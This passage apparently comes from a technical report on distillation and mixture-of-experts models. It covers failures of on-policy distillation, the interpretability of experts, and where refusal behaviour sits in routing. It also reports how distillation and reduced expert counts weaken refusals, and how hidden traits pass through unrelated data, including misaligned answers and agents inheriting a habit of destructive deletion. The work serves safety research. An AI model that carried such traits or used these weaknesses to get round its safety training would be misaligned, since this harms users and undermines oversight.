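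On-policy distillation is particularly weak on long answers. Li and colleagues had a teacher take over unfinished answers from the student. When it took over after 1,000 tokens, its continuations were correct more often than the student's by 37 percentage points, but after 16,000 tokens the advantage was only 2 points. By then the text was unlike anything the teacher would have written, and its scores for the student's tokens were probably not much use either. Training worked best when answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, it became unstable late in the run, and at 15,000 the instability began at the end of the answers and spread towards the beginning.

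The length of the reasoning can also mislead, because shorter reasoning is a saving only if accuracy on hard problems holds up. Length and accuracy therefore need to be measured together. In self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen extra information, such as the solution to a problem. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found that this made five reasoning models worse on long reasoning traces. Yet LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports that a sparse Qwen model with 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters learned from a teacher to reason more briefly without losing performance.

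Loss of variety is easy to detect in extreme cases. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained students to answer questions about a document without seeing it, and some gave the same answer to nearly every question, including one that answered "yes" to 105 of 106. The paper counts a model as degenerate if more than 30% of its answers are identical. Of the 29 cases it found, 25 involved Llama 3.1 on the same set of questions. Those 25 were spread across several training methods, so reverse KL is not the only cause, and a developer can't rule out the problem by choosing a different loss.

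Milder losses show up when a model answers each question many times. R1's 7-billion-parameter student solved 55.5% of the AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt, but 83.3% when its most common answer from 64 attempts was used. The 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6% on a single attempt and the same 83.3% by majority vote. The smaller student evidently still had useful variety after training on R1's text. If a new student's single-attempt score rises but its score over many attempts falls, it has become more consistent by losing solutions it used to find.

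A distilled model may also be much weaker outside the tasks it trained for. R1's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024 on contest mathematics by 28.9 to 9.3. But it lost on science questions (33.8 to 49.9) and on LiveCodeBench (16.9 to 32.9), so anyone who saw only its mathematics score would badly overestimate its overall ability.

Training on a new subject can damage older abilities as well. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on internal company documents and tested both its knowledge of them and its ability to follow instructions:

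| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation from the original model | 41% | 83% |

Mixing in ordinary conversations limited the damage, and distillation from the original model repaired most of the rest while the student kept its new knowledge. The repair worked because the developer knew which ability had weakened and still had a good teacher for it. If nobody tests an ability, such as refusing harmful requests, it could disappear in the same way without anyone noticing.

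## Inspecting a sparse model: what experts and routing reveal

Besides testing a model, researchers examine its internal calculations to try to work out what it has learned. In a sparse model, they can start with a record of which experts the router chose for each token. They disagree about whether an expert does a single job that a person would recognise.

### Why a neuron can mean several things

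The smallest unit researchers try to interpret is the neuron, one of the numbers in the inner layer of a feed-forward block. In a dense model, most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. If a neuron responds to both legal citations and French verbs, its activity alone doesn't show which the model has detected.

The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons in overlapping patterns. The overlap causes errors when two concepts that share neurons occur together, but this is rare because any one passage contains only a few concepts.

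Separate experts could reduce the overlap. If the router sends legal citations to one expert and French verbs to another, the two no longer compete for the same neurons. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this in a toy model that processes no language. The model had to compress a list of 100 numbers, most of them zero and each standing for one concept, into 20 numbers and then reconstruct it. A dense version used all 20 numbers together, while the sparse versions divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense version packed in the most concepts per number and reconstructed the list most accurately. Both the overlap and the gap in accuracy shrank as the number of experts grew.

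All three sparse versions used 20% to 25% of their experts for each input, so the comparison shows the effect of having more and smaller experts, not of activating a smaller share of them. Much of the overlap can remain even with experts. In another experiment, 461 of 1,000 experts did not represent any concept without overlap. The toy model also has no attention, and its concepts occur independently of each other, unlike those in real text. Chaudhari and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the results carry over to real models.

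### Probing the neurons of real models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 language models, some dense and some sparse. They chose 58 concepts, including parts of speech, code elements and LaTeX typesetting commands. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of the concept. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to recognise each concept from the activity of one to 64 neurons. If a probe needs only one neuron, that neuron probably stands for the concept, but if it needs dozens, the model has spread the concept across many neurons.

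In the sparse models, probes using one neuron often did nearly as well as probes using 64. Single-neuron probes did much worse in the dense models, but the gap between sparse and dense models narrowed as the probes used more neurons. OLMoE had cleaner neurons than a dense model from the same family with about the same total number of parameters, so total size doesn't explain the difference. Neurons were also cleaner in sparser models. Qwen3-30B, which uses about 6% of its experts per token, had cleaner neurons than Mixtral, which uses 25%.

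However, the design favours sparse models in two ways. The probes for an expert see only the tokens that the router sent to it. A neuron that responds to both legal citations and French verbs will look perfectly clean if French text never reaches its expert. The filter can also upset the balance between examples and non-examples. If nine in ten of the tokens that reach an expert are examples of the concept, a probe that always answers "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.95. (F1 combines the share of examples a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, and 1 is perfect.)

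The comparison also favors sparse models because they have more probes to choose from. Herbst and colleagues trained probes on every layer of a dense model and on every expert in every layer of a sparse one, then kept the best for each concept. Qwen3-30B has 48 layers with 128 experts each, which gives 6,144 candidates, compared with a few dozen in a dense model. Each Qwen3 expert receives on average 8/128 of the 5,000 tokens, or about 312, and only a quarter of those, about 78, are used for testing. The best of thousands of scores on such small samples will be high partly by luck. This could also explain some of the trend with sparsity, since Mixtral has only eight experts per layer.

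A fairer comparison would give the dense model the same advantages, for example by dividing its tokens into 128 groups by topic, probing within each group and keeping the best result. Until someone does this, the size of the difference is uncertain. The experiment does show that neurons are often easy to interpret for someone who knows which expert handled the token.

### One job or many?

Herbst and colleagues then tried to describe whole experts. For each one, they found the 20 passages in which the expert's output, scaled by its router weight, was largest. A language model read these passages, along with the words the expert made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence label. A second language model used the label to distinguish 10 new passages in which the expert was active from 10 in which other experts were active. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. Many described narrow jobs, such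 as closing brackets in LaTeX or continuing text about the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in tasks like these rather than in broad subjects such as biology.

They also checked the labels against what the experts do. For 30 experts in OLMoE, they wrote sentences in which the expert should promote a particular word. In "the elephant in the room", for instance, one expert should become active at "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors in its layer. OLMoE uses 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so a random expert would be among those eight at most about one time in eight. The control is less convincing, because the expert was inactive 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts, while a random expert would be inactive for 87.5% of tokens. A stronger test would be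 to remove the expert and measure whether the word became less likely.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reached a different conclusion in *RouterInterp* by asking why the router picks an expert. They used sparse autoencoders, which researchers first developed for dense models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a much longer list, with only a few entries active at a time. These entries are called features, and many of them each correspond to a single recognisable concept.

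For each expert in one late layer of OLMoE and one of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, researchers took the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it. They had a language model describe each feature, then sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single theme would have all 20 features in one cluster, while random features would fall into about 50 × (1 − (49/50)^20) = 16.6 clusters. The averages were 10.8 for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss, closer to chance than to a single theme, though the exact counts depend on how finely the clustering divides meanings. One expert, for example, was active for both instructions in the C programming language and herbs and spices.

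Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why one expert can handle unrelated concepts. Unrelated concepts rarely occur together, so they can share an expert without interfering. Load balancing may also send related tokens to different experts. If a training batch covers only a few subjects and every expert must get an equal share of it, the router has to divide each subject among many experts.

They then wrote explanations that list an expert's various roles, and tested them on 15 passages in which the router chose the expert and 85 in which it didn't:

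| Method | F1 on gpt-oss-20b | F1 on OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Counting the expert's most common tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Lasy and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.60 |

These scores don't contradict the 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues reported. Always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67 on their test, where half the passages were positive. Their positive passages were also those where the expert was most active, and their scorer accepted looser matches. Still, 0.49 is modest. On gpt-oss, more than half of the explanations' predictions that the router had chosen an expert were wrong.

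### Why the findings differ

The two groups partly measured different things. Herbst and colleagues described what an expert does when its output is largest, while Lasy and colleagues tried to predict every time the router chooses it. An expert can have a narrow job and still process many tokens that have little to do with it. In OLMoE and gpt-oss, the average expert handles one token in eight, a larger share of text than any narrow subject makes up.

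*SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this explanation. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders with about a million features each on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B. A layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, and the autoencoder computes an active feature's strength by multiplying that output by fixed weights and adding a constant. The strength therefore splits exactly into one contribution per expert, plus the constant.

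In layer 30, the expert that contributed most to an active feature supplied 51% of its strength on average, while the largest router weight averaged 23%. The smallest of the eight contributions averaged 0.5%, compared with 7.4% for the smallest weight. So for any given feature, several of the experts the router selects contribute almost nothing. Over the whole dataset, 57% to 62% of features had exactly one expert that supplied at least a fifth of their strength.

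Zhuo and colleagues then had a language model describe the features that each expert dominated. In an expert that dealt mainly with Java, 86.7% of the features fitted that theme, compared with 1.9% of features taken from other experts. The share was 78.1% for a geometry expert but only 59.1% for one on arithmetic and polynomials. Another expert combined programming algorithms with physical fitness. The researchers measured theme shares for only four experts, all with clear themes, so these figures don't describe a typical expert.

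The remaining disagreement is over whether a single short label can describe an expert. It evidently can for some experts, but the fitness and algorithms expert shows that the mixtures Lasy and colleagues found in routing also occur in what experts contribute. Sparser models may have purer experts because each expert handles a smaller share of the text. None of these studies includes a model as sparse as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where an expert handles one token in 64.

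Some researchers doubt that experts specialise by subject at all. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the experts that three models favoured on exam questions from nine fields. On average, about 87% of the experts favoured in either of two fields were favoured in both. However, the comparison used the routing at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions may all end in much the same way. A comparison over all tokens would be more convincing.

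Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) offer a simpler account of specialisation in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. A router only multiplies and adds, so tokens that the model represents with similar numbers go to similar experts. Experts therefore specialise in whatever the model represents as similar, which may not match any human category. Wang and colleagues confirmed this relationship in five models. They argue that understanding experts is at least as hard as understanding the model's representations, which researchers haven't managed for dense models either.

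### Where safety behaviour sits

If experts have separate jobs, a developer might expect to find the ones responsible for unsafe answers and retrain them. Ordinary safety training updates all the weights, including the router's. Liang, Wang and colleagues found in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) that this training can appear to work because the router sends harmful requests to different experts, while the unsafe ones stay largely unchanged.

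To test this in OLMoE, they recorded which experts the original model used while reading harmful requests. They then forced the retrained model to use the same experts for those requests and let it write its answers normally. The table shows the share of responses that another language model judged harmless, for three sets of requests that the original model often answered:

| Model and routing | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
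|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary safety training | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, with the original routing | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Expert repair | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, with the original routing | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With the original routing, about a quarter to a half of the improvement from ordinary training remained. That training therefore partly repaired the experts, but much of its effect depended on the new routing.

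"Expert repair" in the table is the method that Liang and colleagues propose:

1. Collect pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request, one that the model refuses and one that it answers.
2. Find the experts that are active more often for the answered version than for the refused one. About 10% to 15% of the experts in each layer works best.
3. Freeze the router and train only those experts to refuse.
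4. Freeze the experts and train the router to treat both versions of a request alike. Then repeat the procedure with new pairs.

The comparison somewhat favors this method because its last step keeps routing close to the original, while ordinary training changed the routing five to nine times as much. Restoring the old routing therefore disrupts the conventionally trained model much more, since its experts had adapted to the new routing. Measuring how much general ability each model loses under the old routing would help distinguish a safety shortcut in the routing from ordinary damage.

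Liang and colleagues also tested whether they had found the right experts. When they returned the repaired experts to their original weights, the harmless share fell from 1.00 to 0.31. Resetting an equal number of random experts reduced it only to 0.92, but the method changes only the experts it selects, so this mostly reset weights that had hardly changed. In a stronger test, they copied the repaired experts into the original model without changing the router, and the harmless share rose from 0.10 to 0.74. When they trained random experts instead of the selected ones, the model lost general ability and refused more harmless requests.

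These results show that changing a limited set of experts can produce most of the improvement, but they don't show that safety behaviour is confined to those experts. In OLMoE, 86% to 96% of the selected experts were in the first four of 16 layers, but the average difference in activity between answered and refused requests was about the same in every layer. The early layers stood out because their routing varied more from batch to batch, so the concentration may come partly from the selection rule. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* that refusal is unevenly spread across the parts of three sparse models and that routing statistics don't reliably show where it is.

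After expert repair on all three kinds of request, Qwen3-30B refused 24% of harmless questions that merely sound sensitive, up from 5%. With ordinary training, the refusal rate was 50% to 97%. Expert repair on one kind of request often gave little protection against the others. In long conversations where the attacker adapted to the model's answers, about half of the harmful attempts still succeeded. Liang and colleagues haven't tested the method on a model with more than 47 billion total parameters.

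Refusals can also depend on how many experts the server runs. Some operators save time by running fewer experts per token than the model used in training. In *SafeStart*, Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) ran nine models with about two thirds of the usual number and tested them on harmful requests with added text that discourages refusal. Three gave harmful answers significantly more often, by 6.6 to 18.4 percentage points, while scores on an exam benchmark fell by less than two. Most of the increase arose while the model read the prompt and wrote its first few tokens. Running all the usual experts up to the eighth token of the answer removed nearly all of the increase.

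### Using tools made for dense models

Sparse autoencoders work on sparse models with little change when applied to the list of numbers passed from layer to layer, which dense models also have. Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen models, some dense and some sparse. For the sparse models, it includes some autoencoders with 64 features per number in the list, instead of the usual 16, to capture finer distinctions.

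But these autoencoders read only that shared list, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out in a comparison of published tools. The autoencoders can show that a model has detected a dangerous request, but not which expert acted on it. The method of Zhuo and colleagues can show which expert acted, but it needs a separate autoencoder for each layer, and they covered only three of 48 layers. Lasy and colleagues found that explanations of routing were less accurate where the autoencoder reproduced the model's numbers poorly.

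Researchers also use attribution graphs, which trace how internal features influenced a particular output. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes early trials on two sparse Qwen models, one of which uses 10 of 512 experts per token. One or two experts carried most of the influence that passed through a layer's routed experts, much as Zhuo and colleagues found. Individual experts still seemed to mix several concepts. These observations come from a handful of graphs inspected by hand.

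Because routing switches abruptly, tools that estimate a feature's importance from the effect of a very small change can be wrong about the effect of a slightly larger change. An auditor who edits a feature to test an explanation should check whether the edit also changed the routing.

### What an auditor should record

A routing log is the basic record. It lists the chosen experts and their weights for every token and layer. For V4-Pro, that is 6 × 61 = 366 choices per token. With two bytes for each expert's number and two for its weight, the log takes about 1.5 kilobytes per token, or 1.5 gigabytes for a test of a million tokens. It should also include how many experts the server ran and which software it used, since a log from one configuration may not apply to another.

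Routing logs should record prompts and answers separately, because Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that the experts a model uses to read a prompt don't predict the ones it uses to write the answer. They also found that routers spread their scores more evenly across experts when the text was shuffled or reversed. A more even spread could therefore flag unusual inputs, although scrambled text is much easier to detect than a subtle attempt at misuse.

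Router weights alone can mislead, because an expert can have a substantial weight and contribute almost nothing. For a sample of tokens, the auditor should also record the size of each expert's output multiplied by its weight, which Herbst and colleagues used to find an expert's most important passages. To check safety training by repeating Liang and colleagues' test, the auditor also needs the model's routing from before that training.

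The auditor can also use the log to find experts that a test barely used. If an expert handles one token in 100,000, a test of 200,000 tokens will use it about twice, which is too little to learn much about its behaviour. The auditor can then search for text that activates it more often and add that to the test. Even a test that uses an expert often can miss some of what it does. For example, a test of programming questions would activate the expert that combines algorithms with fitness many times without testing its fitness role. The auditor could find that gap by counting features as well as experts.

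Routing logs also need protection because they reveal something about what users wrote. *RouteScan* (2026), a proposal for auditing models without reading their prompts, measures how much work the chip does for each expert. In its first tests on OLMoE, these measurements contained information about whether a request was harmful, beyond what its surface wording showed. A provider could use them to monitor misuse without storing conversations, but anyone else who obtained them could learn about those conversations.

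## Checking what a student model inherits from its teacher

A student can match its teacher's benchmark score and still refuse fewer harmful requests than it did before distillation. It can also pick up its teacher's preferences even when they appear nowhere in the training data. To find such changes, a developer has to compare the student with both its teacher and the model it started from.

### Skills behind an equal score

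Suppose a teacher and its student each answer 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly. They may get the same questions right, or the student may miss a quarter of the questions the teacher gets right and correctly answer all the ones the teacher gets wrong. In the second case, their results differ on 40% of the questions even though their scores are equal.

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that researchers too readily take equal scores as evidence of equal ability. The main score rarely covers whether a model declines questions it can't answer, recovers from its own mistakes or copes with rare cases. Wang cites a test of distilled programming models that altered their inputs in ways that should not have changed the models' behaviour. The test found discrepancies of up to 62% between teacher and student that did not show up in accuracy scores.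 Under deliberate attacks, students' performance fell by up to 285% more than teachers' did, so where a teacher lost 10 points, a student might have lost 38. Both figures are worst cases, and the test covered only programming models.

Wang proposes that developers publish a "Distillation Loss Statement" with each student model. It would name the intended use, the main score and the other abilities that the use depends on. For each of those abilities, it would give a target, the test conditions, the measured loss and the reason for accepting that loss. For example, a student that answers questions about company documents also needs to decline to answer when the documents don't contain the answer.

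### Refusals lost on harmless tasks

Developers often distil into a small model that has already had safety training. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested whether that training survives when the new data is harmless. They used three teacher-student pairs: Llama with 8 and 3 billion parameters, Gemma with 9 and 2 billion, and Qwen with 7 and 3 billion. Each student learned from Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, partly by imitating the answers and partly by matching its teacher's probabilities. They trained the students with LoRA, a common method that saves memory by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on to its matrices.

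The researchers also varied the format of the training text. Chat models normally receive text with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Some students trained with these markers and some without, but every test used them, as a public service would. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two tests. The last column gives results for ordinary training on the same data, with the markers but without a teacher.

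| Student and test | Before | Distilled without markers | Distilled with markers | Trained without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |

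Distillation with the markers made every student less safe on both tests, but the last column suggests that the teacher is often not the cause. Gemma's large rise on SORRY-Bench and both of Qwen's rises were about the same without a teacher. Distillation did clearly more damage than ordinary training only for Llama and Gemma on HarmBench.

Budathoki and colleagues suggest that a model learns to associate refusal with the markers, and that training on thousands of helpful answers in the same format weakens the association. As evidence, they measured the refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's internal numbers for harmful and for harmless prompts. After distillation with the markers, its similarity to the original direction (1 means identical) fell to 0.53 in Gemma, 0.54 in Qwen and 0.75 in Llama. After distillation without the markers, it stayed at 0.97 or above.

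They also conclude that the student's format matters more than the teacher's, but the evidence for this is weaker. On HarmBench, Llama's rate was 39.8% when both models received the markers and 29.8% when neither did. When only one received them, the rate was 11.4% or 13.4%, close to the original 12.2%. For Llama, at least, the damage depended on whether the two formats matched. A student whose teacher receives a different format might learn less from it, which would also protect the student's refusals.

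Removing the markers is a remedy, but without them Gemma lost most of its improvement in following instructions. Its score rose from 22.4 to 30.2 with the markers but only to 23.6 without them. When half of the examples had markers, the score reached 29.6, but 38.9% of harmful requests on SORRY-Bench succeeded.

### Refusals copied from a safer teacher

A developer might expect better results from distilling refusals directly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried this. They sent about 28,000 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three open models on its answers. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of these. The students' percentages were:

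| Student | Before | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

The rises for Gemma and Qwen persisted when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, but Llama's was too small to distinguish from chance. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA gave 19.8%, so LoRA doesn't explain the result. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points less safe.

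Zhang and colleagues propose three causes that may add up. First, about a third of o1-mini's answers were borderline, meaning they were safe but engaged with a sensitive subject instead of refusing. A small student may learn to engage without learning where to stop. Second, distillation might amplify the teacher's own failures. Third, training on a narrow task might make the student forget some of its earlier safety training, just as its mathematics got worse (the students lost between 5 and 8 points on the GSM8K test).

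The last column of the table supports the explanation based on borderline answers, because two of the three students became safer than they were at the start. But it doesn't rule out amplification. If o1-mini failed on 3.1% of the training prompts too, its answers included almost 900 unsafe ones, and keeping only simple refusals would have removed those as well. General forgetting looks less important for Llama and Qwen, because their mathematics stayed about as poor after training on simple refusals while their safety improved.

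Some of Qwen's rise in unsafe answers may also come from better language skills. Before distillation, it answered 87% of the Swahili prompts with text that made no sense or missed the question. Afterwards, it gave fewer such answers and more unsafe ones. Its earlier safety may partly have reflected poor Swahili, which few developers would want to preserve.

### Hidden traits in unrelated data

The losses above come from text that at least resembles what the student learned. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found that a trait can also pass through text unrelated to it, an effect they call subliminal learning. They first released their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026.

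In the main experiment, researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers in the right format and kept 10,000 of the rest. After training on these, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no comparable shift.

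Students can also inherit more worrying traits. Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which earlier research had found makes a model give harmful answers on many other subjects. They then had it write lists of numbers and removed any list that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining lists gave harmful or hostile answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for control students. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote reasoning traces for school mathematics, even though the researchers kept only traces that reached the correct answer and that another model judged harmless. About 8% of that student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, and some recommended murder.

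Transfer was reliable only when teacher and student started from the same base model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, and an OpenAI developer has said that these two share their initial weights. Pairs such as GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B didn't reliably do so. This is strong evidence that the numbers contain no hidden message about owls in any ordinary sense, because a different model should be able to learn from such a message too. GPT-4.1 nano also showed no new preference when it was given the lists in its prompt instead of being trained on them.

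### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues prove that something similar can happen in any neural network. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical weights, and the teacher then takes one small training step. If the student takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, its weights can't move against the teacher's change. Unless the two changes are exactly at right angles, which is rare, the student also gets better at whatever the teacher's step was meant to improve.

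A model with two weights shows why a student that starts with the same weights as its teacher can inherit changes that its training data doesn't cover. The model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Training raises both of the teacher's weights by 0.1. The student is then trained only to match the teacher's output for the inputs 3 and 1, which is now 0.4 higher than its own. The smallest change that closes this gap raises the student's weights by 0.12 and 0.04. This also raises its output for the inputs 1 and 1, which were not in its training data, by 0.16, compared with 0.2 for the teacher. If the student had started with different weights, the gap would mainly reflect that difference, and closing it could move the weights in an unrelated direction.

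The theorem covers a single, very small training step. It gives no estimate of how strongly a trait will pass from teacher to student in real training, which takes many larger steps and usually uses sampled text instead of exact outputs.

### Replications and explanations

The effect occurs in open models, but inconsistently. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the animal result on Qwen2.5-7B but found a weaker effect on Gemma 3-4B and almost none on Ministral-8B. In the most extreme case, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Training on chess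 moves also transferred preferences, though less strongly than training on numbers.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the mechanism with steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. An instruction to love cats acts much like such a vector, making the model favour cats and slightly changing which random numbers it writes. A student trained on those random numbers can predict them better by learning the same shift, and it picks up the preference for cats as a result. The cat vector affects number choices differently in a different model, so a student built on that model doesn't learn the preference from the teacher's numbers.

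Several tests support this account. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all the effect on students disappeared. Undoing the learned shift in a finished student removed more than half of the new behaviour. Some traits' vectors barely changed the original model when the researchers added them directly, and those traits generally didn't pass to students either. Adding a trait's vector to the original model could therefore help predict whether the trait will transfer, but only if a developer thinks to test for it.

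The main dispute is over how much subliminal learning depends on LoRA. LoRA adds to each matrix the product of two thin matrices, whose width is called the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an add-on of rank 8 has about 66,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer in Qwen was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when all the weights could change. A preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, then fell to 22.0% at rank 256. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with LoRA.

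These two studies make it less likely that a developer who trains all of a student's weights will see the effect, but they don't rule it out. Cloud and colleagues' strongest results came from OpenAI's training service, whose method is not public, and they also found the effect in a small image classifier trained without LoRA. Many developers who adapt open models do use LoRA.

Nief and colleagues also found that the wolf preference nearly vanished when they tested the student with a different system prompt, the standing instruction placed before every conversation. The rate was 50.4% with the training prompt and 12.9% with an empty one. A tester who uses the wrong system prompt could therefore miss an inherited trait.

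Inspecting the data is unlikely to help. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, it did barely better than chance. Examining how the data would change a model looks more promising. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that when a known steering vector had produced the data, the changes that training would make partly lined up with that vector. An auditor with a list of suspected traits could search for such matches. Quantity also matters, since demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). A few stray outputs from a bad teacher are much less concerning than a full distillation set like the 800,000 examples DeepSeek generated with R1.

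### Inherited habits in agents

An agent that acts through software tools can inherit a damaging habit from its teacher, not just a harmless preference such as one for owls. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to delete files and accounts instead of archiving or suspending them. This teacher then carried out 400 safe tasks, such as listing directories. The researchers discarded every record that contained a word like "delete" or "remove" or named a destructive tool, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest.

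On 100 tasks where deletion was possible but unnecessary, the student chose a destructive first action 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The student's figure is an average over three training runs, whose rates ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. In another experiment, where the agent could look things up before acting and its actions took effect, 33.9% of the student's attempts irreversibly destroyed something, compared with 6.4% of the original's.

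Some of the increase in the one-step test came from distillation in general, which Dang and colleagues checked with a control student whose teacher had trained on the same tasks but with reversible actions. Once agents could investigate before acting, the control student no longer differed from the original model, but the deleting teacher's student still did. The training tasks also resembled the test much more closely than number lists resemble questions about owls, so ordinary learning from context may have contributed.

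The filter's rejection rate was itself a warning sign. The filter kept nearly all of the control teachers' 400 records but only 64, 245 and 127 of those from three versions of the deleting teacher. In Cloud and colleagues' work with reasoning traces, filtering similarly removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's output and 12% to 23% of the aligned teachers'. A developer whose filter rejects far more than usual should question the teacher before training on what remains. Dang and colleagues add that heavy filtering can leave a pattern across the data that nobody would notice by reading one example at a time.

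### The form of deliberation

Many students also learn to write reasoning traces. Safety researchers read these traces for signs of what a model will do and why. They often work with small distilled models because these are open and cheap to run. Such a student may deliberate in its traces, or it may mostly reproduce how its teacher's deliberation sounds.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) looked for the point in a reasoning trace where a model settles on refusing. They gave 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts to four open models, three of them distilled, and generated several traces for each prompt and several answers for each trace. Answers to the same prompt varied much less when they came from the same trace, so the trace influences the answer.

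For each of two models, they then took 32 prompts where the outcome depended strongly on the trace. They cut each trace after every sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which had its own safety training with reinforcement learning, the outcome became clear more gradually.

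Small differences in wording could determine whether a student refused. For one prompt about identity theft, the Llama student refused in all 15 attempts when the opening said "someone is asking me how to" do it. When the opening began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" do it, the student complied almost fully, with an average score of 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on a Qwen model distilled from R1. The two students may have learned from their teacher which phrases precede a refusal, without learning to weigh the request.

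The evidence for imitation is suggestive at best. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts where the trace mattered most, and they didn't run the same test on R1. R1 also had a stage of reinforcement learning for safety that its students never had, so their shallow refusals may reflect missing safety training as much as imitation.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, distilled safety reasoning into six small models and examined the cases where those models still gave harmful answers. Many of these answers came with the kind of reasoning the students had learned. On average, the students' token probabilities were closer to those of the same models before distillation in unsafe answers than in safe ones. Students that had learned to write a safety analysis could still answer as they did before distillation.

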